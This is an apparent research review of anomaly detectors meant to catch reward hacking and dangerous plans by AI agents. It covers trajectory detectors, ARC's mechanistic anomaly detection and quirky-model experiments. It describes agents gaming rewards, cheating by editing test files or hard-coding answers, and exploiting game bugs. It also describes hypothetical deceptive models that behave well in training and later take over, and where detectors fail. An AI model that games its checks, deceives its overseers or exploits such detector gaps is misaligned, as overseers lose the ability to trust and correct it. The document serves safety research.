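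The detectors run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for traffic and 32 times for COVID. At regular intervals, they measure how far its action probabilities are from those of the trusted policy in the same situation, using the Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance. They then reduce these distances to a mean or a range, which is the largest minus the smallest. The AUROCs were:

| Subtask | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
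|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one subtask. Both averages were close to chance on the third subtask, where the larger networks stop their cars. The range did much better than the averages on COVID, possibly because a policymaker that acts too early differs from the trusted one on only a few of the 200 simulated days. But the range was the worst of the three detectors on the second merging subtask. Anyone using these detectors as a safeguard would have to choose one without knowing which policies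 were bad.

The samples are also tiny. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, that a detector ranks in the right order. The COVID subtask has only 6 × 7 = 42 such pairs. The mean Jensen-Shannon distance ranked 19 of them correctly, and the range of the Hellinger distance ranked 37 (88.1%). Random scoring would give an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so the 88.1% is probably a real effect. The 81.0% on the first merging subtask is weaker evidence, because that subtask has only three acceptable policies and the standard deviation is about 21 points.

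Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with recall R, the share of anomalies that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

With the best possible threshold for each, all three detectors had an F1 of 0.824 on the first subtask. Flagging every policy would give the same F1, because 7 of the 10 policies there are problematic, so precision would be 0.7 and recall would be 1. The range's F1 of 0.923 on COVID is more convincing, since flagging everything there would give only 0.63.

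Polynomaly scores policies instead of individual plans, and it has to run a policy before scoring it. This still counts as a check before execution if the policy can be run in a good simulator, which exists for traffic. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or sends emails usually has no such simulator.

### Reward hacking during training

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reported a much larger test in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. They trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and three environments designed to encourage reward hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them.

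A system of six detectors had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. But two of the six compare the proxy reward with a measurement of the true objective, and anyone who can measure it has much less need for an anomaly detector. Removing either of the two lowered the F1 from 0.80 to about 0.76. The researchers removed only one detector at a time, so the system could always use the true objective through the other.

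The comparison methods are more relevant here because they measured only how unusual each episode was. A sequence autoencoder, which scores episodes by reconstruction error, had an AUROC of 71.2% and an F1 of 0.70. An isolation forest, which scores a case by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, reached 68.9% and 0.67. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal cases, reached 67.1% and 0.65. The three detectors missed about a third of the hacking or slightly more, and 28% to 31% of their flags were wrong.

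These figures are probably the most direct evidence here on whether unusualness alone can pick out exploits that agents found for themselves. Unusualness helps, but not nearly enough for a safeguard. Labelled examples would normally be an advantage, but a random forest trained on the experts' labels had an F1 of only 0.60, worse than detectors that learned from normal episodes alone. This suggests caution about the exact numbers.

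One of the six detectors closely resembles the surprisal scores described earlier. It learns how often each action follows the previous two in normal episodes, and flags an episode if its perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the normal average. The detector's F1 was 0.79 for a category called objective misalignment. However, Shihab and colleagues list unusual action sequences among the signs of that category, so the test may partly measure whether the detector's output matches the experts' judgment of what is unusual.

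The full system flagged hacking an average of 12.3 episodes after it began. A detector that slow is acceptable for training in a simulator but useless for a single irreversible plan. Shihab and colleagues also found that 67% of hacking developed gradually and 24% appeared suddenly. Gradual hacking could be a problem for a detector that keeps adding recent behaviour to its reference set, because each new episode would look much like the last.

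### From unusual behaviour to suspicious scores

A January 2026 revision of this work, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), uses evaluator stress tests instead. Each test makes a controlled change to an output and checks how the score changes, to find out whether a high score comes from real improvement or from a weakness in the evaluator. For example, if an essay's score falls sharply when somebody removes the headings and bold type, the formatting probably accounted for much of it. Similarly, a simulated robot may lose its unusual speed once an engineer fixes a bug in the physics.

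A stress test could show that a strange plan scores well for good reasons, which an anomaly score cannot do. But the test's designers have to decide which changes should not affect the plan's score, so they need some idea of where the loophole might be. If nobody had thought about ramps, for instance, nobody would have tested whether the traffic agent's score depended on keeping cars off the highway. Anomaly detection is meant for loopholes that nobody anticipated. Stress tests can run before execution if the evaluator can score a written plan or a simulated run.

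The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect reward hacking to look unusual. Early in training, a high proxy score usually goes with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. However, much of the hacking the survey describes looks ordinary. The most common kind exaggerates superficial features such as length, deference or formatting, and another presents a correct answer with made-up reasoning. An agent rewriting its own tests is much rarer in normal work, so an anomaly detector would have a better chance of catching it.

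Programming agents provide many examples of that last kind. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark in which agents can easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. They measured cheating with tests hidden from the agent, language-model judges and a check for edited test files, and compared these methods with human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. All three methods check for cheating directly instead of measuring unusualness. Direct checks are easier when people already know what cheating looks like.

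### Faulty plans from language-model agents

Advani's Trajectory Guard, a detector for language-model agents, is especially close to the proposed safeguard because it can score a complete plan before the agent takes its first step. Advani trained it on 5,752 good plans, some of which were lists of instructions for customer-service tasks and others sequences of tool calls. One part of the detector learns to match each task with its own plan rather than with plans for other tasks. Another part, a small recurrent network, learns to reconstruct the steps in order. On validation data, matching alone had an F1 of 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

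Advani created anomalous plans by having GPT-5 insert one to three bad steps into good plans that he had kept out of training. He told it to write steps that belonged to the right domain and had a valid form but made no sense in the sequence. The detector's F1 was 0.88 on the customer-service plans and 0.94 on the tool calls, and each check took 32 milliseconds.

Standard methods did far worse when given the average of a plan's step representations. A variational autoencoder, another reconstruction method, reached an F1 of 0.69, while a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest scored 0.55 and 0.53. Flagging every plan in the combined test set would give about 0.63. The support vector machine and the isolation forest were no more precise than flagging plans at random. Advani attributes the poor results to averaging, the same problem as with Plan B.

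Some of Trajectory Guard's success could come from plan length, since inserting steps makes a plan longer. Advani reports that the detector's F1 drops from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more, partly because it reconstructs long valid plans poorly. He also acknowledges that anomalies written by GPT-5 make the evaluation somewhat circular.

In further tests on two outside collections, Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal runs, so the tests couldn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%.

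Trajectory Guard's main advantage over a language-model judge is speed. The fastest judge took 557 milliseconds per plan, a delay that matters in a high-volume service but would probably be acceptable for an agent that spends several seconds choosing each step. One judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate on the combined test set, with an F1 of 0.95 against Trajectory Guard's 0.92, and it caught every failure in the second outside collection. Newer judges may be more accurate than the ones Advani tested.

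TrajAD, from Liu and colleagues, learns from labelled anomalies as well as normal runs, so it is closer to a classifier of known faults than to a pure anomaly detector. The researchers started with expert runs in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They changed one step in each run, for example by substituting the wrong tool, adding a loop or announcing that the task was already complete. A language model then continued the run from the altered step. The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them normal. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the assigned type of anomaly 96.2% of the time.

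Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on this dataset. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It correctly identified the faulty step and described the fault 53.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. TrajAD uses the identified step to decide where to roll the agent back, so a wrong choice may leave the fault in place or discard good work. The model makes this diagnosis only after the faulty step has run.

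The researchers also trained a version without simulated physical tasks and tested it only on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% for a model trained on them. This is good evidence that the detector can handle a new domain, but the same procedure made the anomalies in all five domains. A new kind of fault might be much harder to detect, as Lee and Kang found when they tested image detectors on new kinds of outliers.

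*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns rules from logs of normal tool calls. In the paper's example, a clinic agent analyses a patient's symptoms and recommends departments. The detector sorts the agent's tools into levels by the order in which normal runs use them. The tools for analysing symptoms come before the department tools, which share a level and can be used in any order. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress could therefore go through orthopedics or psychiatry first.

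A run that chooses a department before analysing the symptoms fails this structural check. If the order is acceptable, TraceAegis checks whether the steps make sense together. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second check, even if normal runs have used the same tools in the same order.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a corporate procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The abnormal runs broke either the usual order of steps or the logical connection between them. The detector's F1 score was 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement. Flagging every run would have given only 0.32. The detector also caught attacks by a technology company's red team, employees who try to break its systems.

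TraceAegis uses each tool's output as well as its input, so it can check a call only after the agent has made it. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, because a gateway can record the calls. But new runs can only add to its structural rules, never remove an old relationship between tools, so a single bad run in the reference set could have a lasting effect.

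### How close are these tests to the intended use?

None of these three agent tests includes a planner that searched hard for a high score. Their anomalies are mostly runs that researchers altered, attackers manipulated or agents failed to complete. Many are just worse plans. In Advani's telephone example, one inserted step checks for scheduled tower maintenance, which would neither help the customer nor raise the score on any likely proxy.

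These detectors may score an extreme solution much better than a faulty plan. The planner picks every step because it contributes to the objective, so the plan suits the task and its steps fit together. Trajectory Guard measures those two qualities, so it might give a low anomaly score to a well-organized plan for flooding the workplace. TrajAD might do better on the plan that creates many subagents, since it learned to flag redundant steps. But no one has shown this, and that training wouldn't help with an extreme solution that is efficient.

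The normal examples are also a problem because they may leave out unusual but sound plans. Liu and colleagues used a model to remove expert runs whose reasoning seemed unsound, which may also have removed some that were odd but correct. TraceAegis counts a run as abnormal if its structure departs from the patterns in earlier runs, so a useful new sequence of tools can count as an anomaly. A low rate of false alarms on familiar plans therefore doesn't show how often a detector would block a harmless creative one. Since half of TrajAD's test runs are anomalous, its precision would probably be much lower in ordinary use, where bad plans are rarer.

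Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents could have provided a better test. The proxy rewarded them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so their new behaviour was an improvement. Some agents instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Both groups did well on the proxy, and both might have looked very different from a small trusted network. Polynomaly includes only traffic and COVID policies, so it doesn't test whether a detector would give the agents that froze the plane higher anomaly scores than the skilled ones.

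## How would a detector check the reasons behind a plan?

The Riverraid agents that froze their planes scored well on the proxy for a different reason than the skilled agents did. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use such differences by flagging a model's output if it arose for unusual internal reasons, whether or not the input or output looks unusual. Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a non-profit that works mainly on theory. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it has worked out but that its outputs don't reveal.

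### The diamond in the vault

A diamond sits in a vault with cameras pointed at it, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. In the simplest design, which Christiano (2022) described in a comment under the post, a planner uses the model to predict the consequences of each possible action and looks for one after which the diamond still appears on camera.

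That appearance is a proxy. The diamond may appear to be there because it is, or because somebody has tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place. The predicted images can be identical in all of these cases, so a detector that compares them with normal images won't flag the tampering or the fake. But if the model correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, its calculations presumably represent the tampering somewhere.

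The detector starts from trusted data, a set of situations in which people have made sure that the diamond appeared safe because it was safe. The model's predictions for these situations are too specific to be an accident, since millions of pixels form a diamond, views from different angles agree, and the diamond stays in place from one frame to the next. If the model works by simulating physics, the explanation for these patterns might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond in the predicted images.

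Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The video still shows a diamond, but the normal explanation, that its atoms stayed in a stable arrangement, no longer holds. ARC argues that this explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the theft was an enormous disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC suspects, but has not proved, that if the diamond is stolen, the video can't still show a diamond for the normal reason.

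The detector can check how an action leads to the predicted images without checking how the planner came up with the action. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Xu said he wanted the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but that it could be in the vault for any reason. An unfamiliar plan could then pass, which is much harder under scores that compare plans with a reference set. Xu conceded that a sufficiently new way of defending the diamond might still count as anomalous. ARC has sketched a remedy for this problem that uses two sensors. Xu also had no answer for how to tell whether the model evaluating the action predicts as well as the planner does.

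### Strange inputs and strange processing

An ordinary anomaly detector works like the factory inspector in Xu's example, who measures every widget and rejects any that lies several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies when a bad output can match a good one on every available measurement. It looks for outliers in how the model handles an input.

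ARC states the problem in terms of a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On the trusted data D, f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones. If f averages 10 and the new value is 16, familiar reasons might account for 5 of the 6 extra units and leave 1 unexplained.

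Christiano gives an example from number theory. One test for whether n is prime checks if xⁿ = x (mod n) for every integer x, meaning that xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Suppose the trusted data are the primes below 1,000. An ordinary detector would flag a 50-digit prime because it is far outside this range. A mechanistic detector should accept that prime, because it passes the test for the same reason as the trusted primes, and flag 561, which is within the range but passes for a different reason.

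A language model can also reach the same output in several ways. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may not have the right answer, or it may have the answer and be portraying a character who doesn't know it or who is lying.

Christiano wrote that in every case he knew of where a calculation had two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient method existed for telling which one had produced the result. For example, a small change to the prime test stops Carmichael numbers from fooling it. He asked readers for counterexamples. But even if such a method exists, people may not be able to find it. If someone deliberately scrambles a program that outputs 1 when either A or B is true, unscrambling it would reveal which one was responsible, but working out how could be very hard.

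### The algorithm

In the simplest version, a diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which occur with probabilities p₁, …, p_N on the trusted data. People don't know which reasons are bad, but they prepared the data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones together account for less than a small share ε of the cases. ARC calls a set of reasons S plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour:

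Σₖ∈S pₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The detector then gives a new case x the score

g(x) = minimum, over all plausibly good sets S, of the share of the effect on x that S explains.

A score near 1 means every plausibly good set accounts for the case. A low score means at least one of them doesn't, and the detector flags the case. Unlike an anomaly score, this score is lower for more anomalous cases.

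Suppose there are three reasons. In 92% of the trusted cases, nobody tries to steal the diamond. In 7.95%, someone tries and a lock stops them. The remaining 0.05% is tampering. A good explanation of the model's predictions may give tampering a small probability even if the trusted data contain none.

| Set of reasons | Share explained | Plausibly good at ε = 0.001? | Plausibly good at ε = 0.1? |
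|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt, lock, tampering | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| No attempt, lock | 0.9995 | Yes | Yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.9205 | No | Yes |
| No attempt | 0.92 | No | Yes |
| Any set without "no attempt" | At most 0.08 | No | No |

At ε = 0.001, a set must explain 0.999 of the behaviour to count as plausibly good. "No attempt" and "lock" together do so but explain nothing about a case of tampering, so tampering scores 0 and the detector flags it. A case in which the lock stopped a robber scores 1, because both plausibly good sets include the lock. At ε = 0.1, "no attempt" qualifies by itself, so the detector flags the lock as well as the tampering, which would raise false alarms on nearly 8% of ordinary cases. At ε = 0.0001, only the full set would qualify, and the detector would miss tampering.

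When each case has a single reason, the rule amounts to flagging any reason whose share is ε or less. It catches every bad reason as long as ε is at least their combined share, because the set of all good reasons is then plausibly good and explains nothing about a bad case, which makes the minimum 0. Nobody has to know which reasons are good. A case that is half due to "no attempt" and half due to tampering would score 0.5 at ε = 0.001.

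The detector also flags good reasons that are rare. ARC imagines a diamond that appears safe for a billion equally common reasons, perhaps a billion slightly different types of object permanence, with ε set at one in a billion. The detector could not then distinguish any single type from tampering. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, because developers could reduce ε or have the AI propose plans whose reasons occur at their normal frequencies. But reducing ε safely requires confidence that the trusted data contain even less tampering, and people are bad at noticing successful tampering.

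### What would count as an explanation?

The full algorithm replaces the sets with parts of one larger explanation, π, because real reasons are not separate items with known probabilities. A part π′ keeps only some of the mechanisms in π. It is plausibly good if it still explains a fraction 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data.

The detector needs a mechanistic explanation of the model's predictions, one that derives the pattern in them from the model's weights and the inputs. Pointing out that training rewarded accuracy and that real diamonds stay where they are gives only what ARC calls a teleological explanation. That is no use here because it would apply equally to a model that accurately predicts the view from a hacked camera. ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments, since it doesn't expect anyone to prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds in place. Heuristic arguments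 are estimates that start from simple assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent, and change when someone points out structure that the assumptions missed.

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². These probabilities add up to infinity over all n, so there should be infinitely many pairs, although nobody has proved it. Below one million, the same calculation predicts about 6,200 pairs, but there are 8,169. The estimate is too low partly because n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and for similar facts about other divisors gives about 8,250.

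A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes heuristic arguments as a generalized notion of independence, a way of picking out part of a system and treating it as noise. For a neural network, the argument would have to show which activations, the numbers computed inside the network, vary together and why. One way to do this is cumulant propagation, which starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and covariances, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. Christiano also thought that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might supply a suitable notion of explanation. It tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing the activations that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true.

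The definition must not allow cherry-picking. ARC wants the choice of π′ to resemble choosing terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can label individual cases arbitrarily. Otherwise, for any new case, someone could construct a π′ that explains all the trusted data except cases exactly like the new one. That π′ would count as plausibly good, the new case would score 0, and the detector would therefore flag every new case.

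Even with a good definition, someone has to find the explanation. In 2022, ARC proposed learning features of the model and using them to work backwards from the output, but thought there was a good chance that neither this plan nor any other could succeed. Cryptography gives another reason for doubt, because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were that hard to interpret, it would be hopeless to look for the explanation in the finished network. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights.

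### Who checks the checker?

Charlie Steiner, commenting under Christiano's post, suspected that Christiano's proposal only moves the problem. If a second AI has to confirm that the first is reasoning in the usual way, a third may have to check the second. Christiano replied that there would be no second AI. The detector has to search for an explanation of the trusted behaviour and then for a part of that explanation that fails on the new case. A computer can quickly verify a proposed answer to either problem, even if finding one takes a long search. A verified answer is easier to trust than another model's opinion, provided somebody can define the explanation precisely enough to verify it.

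Ramana Kumar separately objected that a model's internal version of object permanence might match the human one on the trusted data without being the same. The mechanistic explanation could then still hold on a new input where the diamond is gone. Christiano answered that it doesn't matter if some explanations cover both situations, as long as another covers only the trusted one, because the algorithm takes the minimum. He did not think Kumar's scenario was possible and asked for a concrete example. Kumar later argued that the approach can't be falsified, because a counterexample needs a model that has registered the theft while the usual explanation for a safe-looking diamond still applies, and these conditions conflict. Neither of them can settle the matter until "explanation" is defined.

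### A model that was misaligned all along

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal. If such a model produced the trusted data, its good behaviour in that data and its later betrayal might have the same reason.

Filan put a version of this objection to Xu. Suppose an AI makes the same plan every day: behave well until day 50, then take over. Training ends on day 40. On day 50, the AI carries out the plan it has had all along, so it isn't obvious that anything in its reasoning is anomalous. Xu replied that an explanation of its behaviour in training would have to mention the check on the date, and would include the fact that the check always came out the same way. On day 50 the check comes out differently, and the detector would flag that change without having to work out what the AI is about to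 do.

Vikrant Varma suggested that a model might reason deceptively throughout training, perhaps because it had read about anomaly detection, so that deception would be part of the normal explanation. Christiano's reply resembles Xu's. Suppose the model repeatedly considers whether to tell the truth or turn on its developers, and always chooses the truth on the trusted data. Replacing that decision with the constant "tell the truth" wouldn't change its behaviour on that data. An explanation that uses the constant is therefore plausibly good, but it can't account for a lie, so when the model lies, the score falls and the detector flags the output.

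This answer seems good for a model whose trusted behaviour was faultless. It is weaker if the model sometimes cheated unnoticed, because then its decision was not constant. If it cheated in 20 of 10,000 trusted cases, the share of cheating is 0.002, so a detector with ε = 0.001 would accept cheating as a normal reason. Balachandran's overlooked memos caused the same kind of error.

A detector that flags every departure from a constant would also flag harmless changes. For example, Xu acknowledged that an AI trained before 2024 has never seen 2024 as the date. Describing the AI's reasons more broadly would avoid this. An AI that learned to add small numbers uses the same procedure for larger ones, and an AI journalist could cover an unprecedented coup with its usual methods. But Filan objected that a description broad enough to treat learning chess as familiar might also treat "waiting for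 a chance to take over" as familiar, which Xu called an extremely valid objection. Nobody has shown that a single level of detail would let the detector flag a betrayal without also flagging a new year.

Xu divides the problem by whether new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted data. If they do, he is willing to flag every mechanism that hasn't occurred before. With a million trusted samples, he expects false alarms on roughly one new case in a million, and more samples would reduce that rate. His estimate depends on how many harmless mechanisms there are. If a billion were equally common, a million samples would cover at most 0.1% of them, and the detector would flag nearly every new case. A changed distribution is harder to handle because more samples from the old one may not help.

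### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubtful that the programme could succeed. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) starts with the programme's central assumption, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has a heuristic explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. Matolcsi finds the principle plausible but dubious, and points out that a formal language for heuristic arguments would revolutionise mathematics.

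Matolcsi worries more about facts that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote those words together, and the full reasons lie in American history. An explanation of the model has to treat this as a brute fact about the data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if it also treated "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would be worthless for safety, because the model could be behaving well deceptively and the explanation wouldn't reveal it. ARC had no clear way to distinguish the brute facts an explanation can include from those it must explain.

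ARC planned at the time to use an automatic search to select what to explain, guided by a measure of how good the explanation was. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a measure. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts that bear on deception. The search also has to run alongside training, most of which is next-word prediction, so the explanation would have to be general enough to cover whatever the model does later.

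Other agents make the reasons behind a plan harder to check. People explain the food in a shop by saying that the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, and any short explanation of a world full of agents needs steps like this. But "the AI is competent and its goal is to keep a diamond on camera" fits tampering as well as honest protection. The same is true if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, which is how the cauldron agent got round its weight limit. A detector that accepted this sort of step would miss one of the most obvious ways for a planner to reach an extreme solution.

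Two replies under Matolcsi's post show how ARC's position has changed. In the early reply, an ARC researcher agreed that empirical regularities were a serious problem and listed false alarms among his own main worries. After further discussion, he accepted that any realistic application would face the problem. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave much bolder answers, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from outside it. For example, ARC should be able to work out, more accurately than by playing out a set of games, how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning.

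The 2026 reply also removes the need to choose what to explain. ARC used to imagine a single estimator G(X | π) of a quantity X, given an explanation π. It now imagines a family Gₘ(X | π), where m is the amount of computation spent on estimating X. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of roughly the same size, built up during training, and minor details would be left to the computation. Any brute facts in the explanation should preferably be simple. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner biased toward simplicity would not adopt it.

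These answers are clearer than the ones Matolcsi had to work with, but they make the plan more ambitious, and ARC has not yet carried it out. The answer about brute facts relies on separating facts about the data from the workings of the model, which is not ARC's main focus at present. The reply simply agrees with Matolcsi about AIs that build other AIs and offers no guarantee for that case.

### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

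Matolcsi reports that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. In 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research on formalizing heuristic arguments and another third on using them for mechanistic anomaly detection. The test case for detection was backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reoriented in 2025 around the more concrete goal of doing better than random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, also describes a move away from the original ELK framework.

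The new work rests on the matching sampling principle, the claim that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. *A Mike's-Eye View* explains "mechanistic" as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. In its example, each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 530 of 1,000 examined numbers score +1 and 470 score −1, their total is +60, and sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000 = 0.06. A mechanistic estimator may instead start from the presumption that the scores are evenly balanced and unrelated. The examined scores then provide no information about the other billion or so numbers, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or almost exactly 0.

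A model that has behaved well in 1,000 tests may still be deceptive, since a deceptive model would also have behaved well in them. One algorithm from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, more efficiently than sampling. This result holds on average over random weights, with inputs that follow a bell curve. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have also launched a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms. Jacob Hilton of ARC says the prizes total at least $100,000.

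However, random networks have no goals to hide, and a detector would have to work on trained ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding the structure in a computation and using it to improve an estimate. It treats mechanistic anomaly detection as optional, and nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The paper's author can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

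If that succeeds, ARC's main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower the estimate. This training would make a planner less likely to propose a disastrous plan, but it would not involve inspecting each plan before execution.

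## How well has checking internal reasons worked in experiments?

Experimenters have gone ahead without a definition of an explanation from ARC. They record a model's activations on trusted inputs, then give new inputs an anomaly score based on how far the activations depart from that record. They hope that a model that answers for an unusual reason will also have unusual activations, although nothing guarantees this. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors on models that had two known ways of answering a question.

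### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, introduced quirky models in December 2023. To make them, its researchers fine-tuned language models on questions that named a character, such as whether Alice thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. They trained the models to give the correct answer when the prompt named Alice and the answer from a fixed but unreliable rule when it named Bob.

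Bob is sometimes right. If he checked sums by looking only at the last digit, for example, he would correctly accept 14 + 23 = 37 and wrongly accept 14 + 23 = 47. Alice would also accept the first sum, but for a different reason. The detector learns only from Alice's answers and has to give Bob's higher anomaly scores. This setup stands in for a planner that normally favours plans because they do the job, but occasionally favours one because it exploits the proxy.

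EleutherAI's first detector had an average AUROC of 95%, but every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by checking for the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test data came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. A good detector had to accept harder questions and unfamiliar Alice-like names as normal while still flagging prompts with Bob-like names. With the extra names, detection on one of the models was at least as hard as before on every task except modular addition.

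### What the detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. Their simplest detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance between a case's activations at a given layer and the trusted average. Others used the local outlier factor, which is high when a case's surroundings are much sparser than its neighbours' surroundings.

Attribution features are closer to the idea of a reason, because they estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. Let S be the model's preference for "yes" over "no", a the activation of one component, and ā its average. Replacing a with ā would change S by roughly

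ΔS ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ ∂S/∂a.

If the activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is −1, so the component was pushing the model toward "yes". The detector collects these effects for all attention heads in a layer and flags a case if their pattern is unusual. A variant called probe shift estimates how much the same replacements would harm a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its intermediate activations.

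Two other methods transform the activations before scoring them. A sparse autoencoder turns them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and one score counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted data. A normalizing flow maps the activations to a simple, known distribution. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell common misconceptions from true statements, in case Bob's errors looked like misconceptions inside the model. They also tried rephrasing questions to see how easily the model changed its answer.

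All of these are online detectors, which learn from trusted data alone and score each new case as it arrives. Offline detectors also receive the whole unlabeled batch of test cases. The best offline method, quantum entropy, gives high scores to cases that lie far out in directions where the test batch varies more than the trusted data. Checking a plan before its first execution is normally an online problem. EleutherAI also points out that a batch helps most when anomalies repeat. Bob always uses the same strategy on a given task, but a planner might find a different loophole every time.

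### Results by task and model

For each task, the table gives the online detectors' average AUROC and the AUROC of the best one. Asterisks mark tasks on which the model did not properly learn to answer differently for Bob.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 91.9% | 100% | 89.8% | 100% |
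| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 87.8%* | 99.9%* | 89.0% | 100% |
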